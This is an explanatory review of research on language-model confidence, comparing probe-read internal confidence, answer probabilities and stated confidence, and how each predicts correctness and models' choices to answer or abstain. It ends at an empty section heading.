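# Whether language models act on their internal confidence or on the confidence they state

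## What are internal confidence, stated confidence and action, and how is each measured?

A language model's confidence is its estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers measure it in three main ways: from the model's internal activity, from the probability the model gives its answer, and from the number it writes when asked how sure it is. These measures often give different results. This makes it hard to give a model a rule such as "act only if you are at least 90% sure", because the rule means something different for each measure, and the model's behaviour may not follow any of them.

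Suppose a model must choose whether a hare's nest is called a form, a sett, a drey or a holt. It correctly picks "form" and gives that option a probability of 0.6. When a user asks how sure it is, it writes 95%. It can then submit the answer or pass, and it passes. Applying the 90% rule to the stated 95% would have predicted that it would submit. Passing fits the 0.6 better, but one case can't show whether the 0.6 influenced the decision.

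### Hidden states and answer probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model on which many of the relevant experiments rely. Each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

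$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term transforms each token's vector separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the vector after the attention term has been added. These running vectors are the model's hidden states, and internal confidence is the information about certainty they hold, whether or not it reaches the output. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, the hidden state at the token just after an answer (the post-answer state) can carry information about the question and the answer, but not about a later request for a confidence rating.

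The model uses its last hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The answer probability is the probability of the chosen answer. In a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of one token, such as the option's number. A free-text answer has several tokens, so a common measure is their average log-probability.

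Raw answer probabilities tend to be too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this in image and text classifiers and proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant $T$ before the softmax. $T$ is chosen on a separate set of questions so that the resulting probabilities match observed accuracy. If four options have logits 8, 4, 1 and 0, the top option has a raw probability of 0.98, which falls to 0.60 with $T = 4$. A temperature of 4 is realistic. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitted a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the fitted values in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Because 0.98 and 0.60 may describe the same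 network state, an answer probability means little unless the reader knows whether it has been rescaled.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the number or label a model produces when a prompt asks how confident it is; papers call it verbal or verbalized confidence. Prompts usually ask for an integer from 0 to 100 when they want a number, and offer a list of phrases when they want a label. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and converted each to the midpoint of its range, so "Almost certain" counts as 0.95. The paper also reworded the list so that every label begins with a different token, which made it possible to track how strongly the model favored each label from its logits.

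In both versions, the prompt contains the question and the answer the model gave earlier. The answer probability is therefore measured as the model chooses its answer, while the stated confidence comes from a second pass after it has answered. The two may not agree.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration and discrimination are two separate qualities of a confidence signal. A signal is calibrated if its numbers match accuracy, so about 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. A signal discriminates well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

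| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Submitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.7 | no | yes |
| D | 0.6 | yes | no |
| E | 0.5 | no | no |

AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is a little off, since confidence averages 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6. A model that gave 0.6 to all five answers would be perfectly calibrated on this set but would have an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

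Temperature scaling improves calibration and mostly leaves ranking unchanged. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues therefore treat AUROC, which depends only on ranking, as unaffected by it. This is exactly true with two answer options but only roughly true with four. For example, at a temperature of 4, a confidence of 0.88 becomes 0.62 if the remaining probability is all on one other option, while a confidence of 0.89 becomes 0.43 if the remainder is spread evenly over the other three, so the ranking of the two questions reverses.

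Stated confidence can be rescaled in the same way by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for one model's stated confidence on medical questions was 47.9. At that temperature, a stated 95% becomes about 51.5%, and a stated 100% becomes about 62%. A model that acted only when its rescaled confidence reached 90% would therefore never act, even though rescaling doesn't change the ranking of its answers by confidence. The paper concludes that better ranking helps a model choose which questions to answer, while better calibration does not necessarily help.

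Rating format seems to matter less, at least for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, its labelled ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.73 and 0.16 for its numeric ratings.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes "faithful calibration" as a match between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In the hare example, the stated 95% looks unfaithful to the 0.6, even though the answer was right.

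### What counts as an action

The same survey distinguishes monitoring, which is judging one's own uncertainty, from control, which is using that judgement to decide what to do next. Actions belong to control. A model can answer, or it can abstain, either by choosing an extra option that commits it to nothing or by saying "I don't know" in place of an answer. It can also delegate the question to a tool or a stronger model, or revise an answer it has already given. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps first, can also stop reasoning and commit to an answer.

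Reports and actions are sometimes hard to tell apart. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B judge its earlier answer with a yes or a no and then answer again. The yes or no is a report, and the new answer is an action. When the earlier answer was wrong, the model changed it 97% of the time if it had just marked it as wrong and 27% of the time if it had just endorsed it, so the judgement strongly predicted revision but did not fully determine it.

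If abstaining is one of the listed options, it takes probability away from the answers, so confidence measured then partly reflects the decision whether to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues therefore measured confidence in a run without that option, and used it to predict what the models did when asked the same questions with the option included.

The confidence values in the table above can also be scored against "Submitted?" instead of "Correct?". Their AUROC is then 1, because every submitted answer has a higher confidence than every withheld one. The signal's decision–truth gap is the difference between the two AUROCs, 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. A positive gap means that the signal predicts the model's action better than it predicts the model's correctness. The model in the table starts to submit at a confidence somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. Real models switch gradually, so researchers fit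 a curve, $\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C \cdot \text{confidence})$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The effective threshold is the confidence at which the model submits half the time, $-\beta_0/\beta_C$. It can differ from the stated threshold, which is the level in the instruction or the level the model gives as its own.

### Reading and changing a hidden state

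Researchers measure internal confidence by training a linear probe, a small classifier or regression of the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. The probe takes a hidden state $h$ and predicts some property, such as whether the answer is correct. It learns the weights $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

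A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three hidden units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies only the second unit. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to any other value wouldn't change the output. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found something similar in real models. They could decode stated confidence from the token that follows the post-answer token, but interventions at that position had no effect on the rating.

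Activation steering is one such intervention. The experimenter averages the hidden states from high-confidence cases, subtracts the average from low-confidence cases, and adds the resulting direction $v$ to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards high confidence and a negative one towards low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues built their direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, all from questions the model had answered correctly, so that the contrast would reflect confidence rather than accuracy. A related method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another.

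If steering an internal state changes the model's behaviour, the state has a causal influence on that behaviour, but it is less clear what else one can conclude. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction can change several features at once. They also warn that the model may use a piece of information even if removing it has no effect, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

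### Three causal pictures

Three different arrangements could lie behind the model that wrote 95% and then passed.

In the report-driven picture, the stated number causes the action. Once the number is in the text, the model can use it like any other text. A correlation between stated confidence and action is consistent with this picture but cannot establish it, because something earlier might cause both. A study rules the picture out by design if it collects the number in a separate run, because the number is then absent from the text when the model acts. Confirming the picture would require changing the written words while holding everything else fixed. *Nudgeability* (2026) describes a test of nearly this kind, in which experimenters inserted a confident or a doubtful sentence into a model's half-finished reasoning. Across 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, the median difference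 in how often models delegated was 20.6 percentage points. Written confidence can therefore change an action, but this test does not show whether a number the model produces by itself has the same effect, because the experimenters supplied the words.

In the shared-state picture, one internal state drives both the confidence a model states and the action it takes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues for this picture and explicitly does not claim that the stated confidence causes the later decision. Correlations could show that a single probe predicts both, and that the stated number adds little to predictions of the action once the probe's reading is known. Only an intervention could show that the model uses the state. The experimenter would have to push the state towards confidence and check both that the stated number rises and that the model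 becomes more likely to commit. The picture allows a high stated number without a commitment to act. A model might state 95% when its internal state is middling but commit only when that state is very high, in which case the hare example contains no contradiction.

In the separate-states picture, a model's stated confidence and its actions come from different internal states. The two may still correlate, because an easy question tends to raise both. A weak correlation could show that the two signals overlap only in part. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that stated confidence and calibrated answer probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in four models. But two noisy measurements of a single state would also correlate weakly. Much stronger evidence for separate states would be a pair of interventions, one that changes only the stated confidence and one that changes only the action.

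A shared state might drive the action, and the written number might also influence the action once it is in the text.

### First-order and second-order confidence

The main experiments borrow a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, separate the evidence behind a choice, $X_{act}$, from the evidence behind confidence in that choice, $X_{conf}$. In a first-order account they are the same quantity. A person who must say whether a pattern moves left or right picks the side the evidence favours, so confidence can never fall below 0.5 and the person can never conclude that the choice was a mistake. In a second-order account $X_{conf}$ is a distinct, partly correlated sample, and the person combines it with the choice just made, much as one would judge somebody else's decision. The evidence can then contradict the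 choice, and people can notice their own errors. (Evidence that arrives after the choice would also allow this, without a separate sample.)

For a language model, the answer probability is used as a proxy for $X_{act}$. If the model always outputs its most probable token, its chosen option always has the highest probability, so this signal alone could never show that the choice is wrong. Stated confidence is the proposed readout of $X_{conf}$. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues compare the two to recall and recognition. Someone can fail to recall a name and still recognise that the name they came up with is wrong. The separate-states picture is incompatible with a purely first-order account. A second-order account is compatible with separate states but doesn't require them, because a model could evaluate its answers independently and use that same evaluation both to report its confidence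 and to decide what to do.

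## Do hidden states predict correctness better than the confidence a model states?

A model's hidden states hold information about whether its answers are right, as they should if the model evaluates its own answers. In the open models that researchers have tested, a probe that reads this information usually ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, often by 0.1 or more in AUROC. It is less clear what this reveals about the model. Part of a probe's success can come from detecting which questions are hard. Researchers also train the probe on answers marked right or wrong, while the model usually gets no such training in stating its confidence.

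### Early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced two measures of self-evaluation. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it judges an answer it has proposed. For P(IK), short for "I know", researchers train the model to predict whether it can answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. Models did well on both, although P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

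Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of two language models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, which, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains, kept the classifier from depending on any one topic. Its accuracy on individual topics was between 60% and 80%. When the researchers asked the models whether a statement was true, accuracy never exceeded 56%.

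How well a probe predicts correctness depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the last of these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. P(True) reached 0.74, and the best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.75. On tasks that need different skills from those the probes were trained on, the probes did no better than token probabilities.

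Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They scored every answer with a probe of the model's hidden states and with measures based on its output, then counted how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same question. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, so its answer probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only 3 of 8 pairs. The probe did so in all 8. Across three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based measure, P(True), with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers also tried asking the models for a numeric score but left it out because it performed poorly.

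### Probes against stated confidence

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence in five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using nine datasets of factual recall, mathematics and logic questions. Each model stated the probability that it would answer correctly, then answered, then stated the probability that its answer was correct. The probes were applied to the hidden state at the end of each request for a probability, so the probe's prediction and the stated probability were based on the same text. The table shows the probe's advantage over the stated probability. A negative change in calibration error means the probe was better calibrated.

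| Domain | AUROC, before answering | Calibration error, before answering | AUROC, after answering | Calibration error, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | +0.11 | −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.17 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Logic | +0.09 | −0.20 | +0.15 | −0.18 |

The probes predicted correctness better than stated confidence in every comparison, but they were not very accurate. After the model had answered, their AUROC was 0.76 on facts, 0.72 on logic and 0.67 on mathematics. In mathematics, this means that for about a third of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe scored the incorrect answer higher. Some of the information the probes used was already present in the hidden states before the model answered. Kale trained a predictor on these pre-answer states to reproduce the estimates of the post-answer probe. Its AUROC on facts was 0.73,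 compared with 0.70 for a probe trained on the pre-answer states in the usual way. These predictors did much worse when tested on a different domain from the one they were trained on.

Smaller models can state almost the same confidence for every question. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Probes on the same questions ranged from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.84 at a middle layer, in line with the 0.6 to 0.8 that Cacioli reports from earlier work on small models. The spread of the model's probabilities over the first token of its response gave an AUROC of 0.70, so much of the advantage over stated confidence did not require a probe.

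Other studies compared calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts real-world events. Its stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. The calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar advantage for a probe that reads the hidden state just before the answer, in reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters.

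None of these probes covers the strongest models. Companies do not publish the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Kale could test only the stated confidence of those two.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence could predict correctness less well than a probe because it is a noisy version of the information the probe reads, or because the model computes it from something else. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the two signals are largely separate inside the model.

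They used three prompts: an answer-only prompt, a rating-only prompt that had the model rate its chance of answering correctly, and a joint prompt for both tasks. They had the model answer each question 50 times to measure its accuracy on that question, then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the answer-only prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at $r = 0.80$, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence. On held-out questions, this kind of probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. A probe trained on the rating-only prompt to predict the model's stated confidence explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

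Each probe has a vector of weights, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity compares two directions:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy probe's direction and the stated-confidence probe's direction stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so moving a hidden state along one direction would barely change the other probe's reading.

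A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two very different directions can also have the same effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found two directions 81° apart in Qwen3-1.7B that each made the model open its reply with a refusal.

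Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger check, in which they found ten directions for each signal and removed one signal's set from the hidden states. Without the accuracy directions, a new probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Without the stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, depending on the layer. The two signals are thus mostly separate in this model, but at some layers more than a quarter of the accuracy probe's explanatory power comes from their overlap.

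The relation between confidence and accuracy in the hidden states also changes with the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared the direction from the average low-confidence state to the average high-confidence state with the direction from low accuracy to high accuracy. When the model only had to rate itself, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. Under the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15, where the direction of higher ratings pointed largely towards lower accuracy.

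They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats the effort of a hard problem as a sign of engagement, which inflates its rating. The design does not support that explanation well. The joint prompt has the model give its rating before its solution, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must come from the request to do both tasks.

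### Steering the stated number towards the probe

Miao and Ungar then used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. To do this, they first computed a steering direction for stated confidence. They asked the model each question with eleven versions of the rating prompt, some of which urged it to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over questions. Because each subtraction compares hidden states for the same question, the direction should not reflect difficulty.

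Adding this direction changed the ratings as expected. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average rating was 64.7% without steering, 99.0% at a strength of +0.75 and 23.1% at −0.75. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings changed less on some datasets. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its average rating rose only from 52.6% to 64.1% over the same range of strengths.

The correction starts with the accuracy probe, which reads the hidden state before the model answers and estimates its chance of success. The experimenters rescale these estimates, preserving their order, to fit observed accuracy on separate questions. They then measure the average rating at each steering strength and use these measurements to find the strength that gives a target rating. With Mistral-7B, a strength of −0.5 gave an average rating of 51.4%, so a question with a probe estimate of about 51% would get roughly that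 strength. The model produces its rating under steering in a separate run, so steering doesn't change its answers.

On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of the stated confidence from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The error fell by factors of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the 4 to 7 the paper gives. For Mistral-7B, the average gap between a question's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 40.0 to 9.3 points.

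All the new information in this experiment comes from the probe, so anyone who has the probe's estimate could show it to the user directly. The experiment shows that experimenters can set a model's stated confidence question by question, but it does not show whether the model could use the accuracy signal without help.

### Hard questions or wrong answers?

A probe can reach a good AUROC without using any information about the answer. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a probe that only detects hard questions will give most wrong answers low scores.

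Some of a probe's accuracy may come from detecting how difficult a problem is. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave models 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems and probed their hidden states as they began to reason. After only four tokens, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. But Qwen3-8B, one of the models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so the easy/hard label alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was still 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so its predictions reflected more than the label. However, problems within each group also vary in difficulty, and this test does not control for that.

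Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested the difficulty explanation more directly with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The model answered each synthetic logic question four times. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. In a first experiment, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

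That comparison is across questions, so differences in difficulty can help the probe. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin therefore gave the rival predictor simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof. With these, the rival predictor scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain from adding hidden states ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may have been no gain.

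The within-question test rules out difficulty as an explanation by checking whether the probe scores a right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question. It did so in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features, so the hidden states contained information about something other than difficulty. That information was also in the text, since a simple classifier based on word counts scored 75% using the same 48 tokens. In most pairs the model had reached its wrong answer sooner than its right one, and the probe's success came almost entirely from those pairs, which suggests that it was detecting how quickly the model reached an answer. On school mathematics problems the probe favoured the right answer in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

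Kirin did not ask the model to state its confidence, so these results show how much question difficulty can inflate a probe's score, but not how a probe compares with stated confidence. The ranking test by Gekhman and colleagues is better evidence that probes can detect more than difficulty. It also compares answers to the same question, and the probes had an advantage in all three models.

Prompt features are a broader version of the same problem. Kazei compared probes with four classifiers that use only features of the question, including its wording, its subject and Kazei's guess at its difficulty. On 784 factual questions, hidden states improved predictions of Qwen3-1.7B's correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. The improvement was 3.0 points for facts from before the model's training cutoff, but for obscure facts the predictions were 2.5 points worse.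 All three differences are within the variation between test splits.

In Llama 3.2 3B, hidden states added 21 to 25 points on two standard trivia datasets, compared with 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B on one of them. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests the cause is Llama's training, in which developers taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but incorrectly. If that is right, how much a probe can read about correctness depends partly on whether training encouraged the model to represent it.

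Difficulty is a good basis for confidence, and a model could also use it when it states its confidence. The finding that probes predict correctness better therefore still holds despite the confound, but it is weaker evidence that the model has evaluated its own answer, which a second-order account requires.

### An uneven contest

A probe has another advantage over the stated number because it is trained on hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while researchers usually use the stated number unadjusted. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself from this training instead of revealing what the hidden state encodes.

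Some of the probes' lead over output-based signals disappears when both are fitted to labelled examples. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two kinds of probe had the best scores among six unadjusted confidence signals. After Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from each signal to observed correctness, the output-based signals nearly matched the probes. The best of them had a Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.187, compared with 0.184 for the linear probe.

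Because this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of answers, it would not close the ranking gaps that Kale and Cacioli found. Closing them requires the stated number to carry more information, which training can achieve. Cacioli sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B, counted how many were right, and trained the model to state a confidence based on the count. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the best probe. This result was exploratory. The planned version of the experiment failed. It had excluded questions whose most common answer was wrong, which left almost no examples of low confidence. The successful version lowered the model's accuracy by 7.5 points, and the trained model rarely stated a confidence other than 5% or 95%.

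A comparison by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, removes part of the advantage from the other side. Their probes learned to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree, and not whether they would be right. On 842 questions put to Qwen2.5 models, the stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an error of 0.037 against 0.050. But it achieved this by staying close to the overall accuracy of 28%. The probe was better at separating questions with high and low accuracy. On a standard measure of this, called resolution, it scored 0.052 and the stated confidence 0.032. (Some of this could reflect differences between the models and tasks in the pool.)

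In the same study, the confidence that models stated depended heavily on the prompt. The models rated their confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once with five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two ratings was only 0.13, partly because almost nine in ten of the numeric ratings were 90 or higher and so varied little. How much better a probe does than a small model's stated confidence therefore depends on how the experimenters word the prompt. Larger models may be more consistent. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that numbers and labels predicted correctness about equally well in Gemma 3 27B.

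### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". In their view, the model has a usable estimate of its own accuracy but fails to put it into words. An accurate probe does not show that the model forms or uses such an estimate. Hidden states contain information such as a question's topic, length and wording, and a regression trained on labelled examples can combine these to predict whether the model will answer correctly, even if the model never combines them that way.

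The probe might also be detecting something that only correlates with correctness. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. This would make sense if it was detecting whether the model had a settled answer, since settled answers are often but not always correct. Ashok and May (2025) found in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* that probes on a prompt's hidden states could predict whether a model would abstain, but not whether its multiple-choice answer would be wrong.

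Intervening along the directions that correctness probes find has had little success so far. Miao and Ungar steered along the direction for stated confidence, so they did not test whether the accuracy signal has any effect. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B along a correctness direction. Pushing either way had similar effects and changed only a few borderline answers, whereas pushing along a refusal direction made the model open with a refusal on nearly every question it had been getting wrong. Kirin tried several ways of using probe signals to improve Ouro-RLTT's answers, including steering, and none worked. These failures don't prove that the models ignore the information, since the experimenters may have pushed at the wrong layer or with the wrong strength.

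Gekhman and colleagues give the clearest case of a model not acting on information that a probe can read. For 9% of their questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe scored that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list of candidates.

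## Which signal better predicts whether a model answers or holds back?

Answer probability and stated confidence both help predict whether a model will answer or hold back, and using them together predicts this better than using either alone. In models that answer without reasoning first, neither is clearly the better predictor. In reasoning models, stated confidence usually predicts much better, partly because researchers have no good way to measure answer probability in those models. Stated confidence predicts the model's decision much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, while answer probability predicts both about equally well.

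### Measuring confidence before abstention is possible

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked the model the same 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA in two rounds. A smaller Gemma model wrote three wrong options for each question. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, these ranged from a plausible name, Kazuo Tanaka, to "Golden Gate". In the first round, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded its answer probability, rescaled it with a temperature fitted on other questions, and asked for a confidence label in a separate run. In the second round, they added a fifth option that let the model abstain. In the prompt, they urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

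GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small gain in accuracy for skipping more than half of the questions. If GPT-4o would otherwise have repeated its first-round answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld were correct, so whether it answered was only loosely related to whether it was right.

To see what the decisions did track, the researchers fitted the logistic curve for abstention with a second predictor, question difficulty:

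$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{Conf} + \beta_D\,\text{Diff})$$

Conf is the rescaled answer probability from the first round. Diff is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs with shuffled options that produced the right answer, so higher values mean easier questions. With confidence as the only predictor, its coefficient $\beta_C$ was −4.87. When the chance of abstaining is near 50%, a rise of 0.1 in confidence therefore lowers it by about 12 percentage points.

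The researchers tested whether confidence predicts abstention better than a question's general difficulty, the obscurity of the fact it asks about, or its topic and wording. For obscurity they used a retrieval score, which measures how closely a question matches the text that a Wikipedia search returns. For topic and wording they used ten numbers summarising an embedding of the question, a vector that represents its meaning. They judged each predictor by its pseudo-R², which is 0 if it does no better than predicting the same abstention rate for every question. Confidence scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, the embedding 0.017 and the retrieval score 0.005. In a combined model, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor.

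However, the measures compared with confidence were crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which all received a retrieval score of zero, and the ten embedding numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the embeddings. Confidence clearly predicted GPT-4o's decisions better than these measures did, but better measures of obscurity or topic might have done better. A pseudo-R² of 0.106 also leaves most of the variation in those decisions unexplained.

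### GPT-4o's effective threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues put GPT-4o's effective threshold at about 77%, but the figure depends on which predictors the curve includes. The coefficients for confidence alone give 56% (2.746/4.871), while those of the full model give 77% when difficulty and the retrieval score are at their averages. The higher figure fits GPT-4o's overall behaviour better, because it abstained more than half of the time and so its typical confidence should be below its threshold. If its rescaled confidence was well calibrated, it averaged close to 64%, which is below 77% but above 56%.

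GPT-4o's chance of answering rises only gradually with its confidence around the 77% threshold. The model would still abstain on about a quarter of the questions on which its confidence was 97%, and would answer about a quarter of those on which it was 57%. Someone who knew the threshold exactly would therefore still often mispredict individual decisions.

Other models behaved differently under the same instructions. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27% of the questions and had an effective threshold of about 38%. Question difficulty still clearly affected Gemma's decisions after the researchers controlled for confidence, but its effect on GPT-4o's decisions was marginal. Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models in the study (GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B). The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

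First-round confidence is useful only if it still applies in the second round, and it mostly did. In 82% of cases, GPT-4o's first-round choice was still its most probable real option in the second. In all four models, the probabilities of the real options shifted more when the model abstained than when it answered. The researchers suggest that a model reassesses its options when its confidence is low. A simpler explanation is that when two options are close in probability, any change in the prompt can reverse their order.

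### Stated confidence as a second predictor

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues then added stated confidence to the analysis. Stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than answer probability did, but it improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability and difficulty. Answer probability also improved predictions based on stated confidence. Both results held when the models had an explicit threshold to follow and when the researchers rescaled stated confidence to match accuracy.

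They interpret this as evidence that a second, evaluative signal contributes to the decision. But two noisy measurements of a single state would also predict the decision better together than either would alone. For example, two imprecise thermometers in the same room would predict whether somebody turns on the heating better than one would, because averaging their readings cancels some of the errors.

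Stated confidence predicts correctness less well than internal confidence does. If it is only a noisier reading of the same underlying state, it should also be worse at predicting anything else that depends on that state, including whether the model abstains.

### The decision–truth gap

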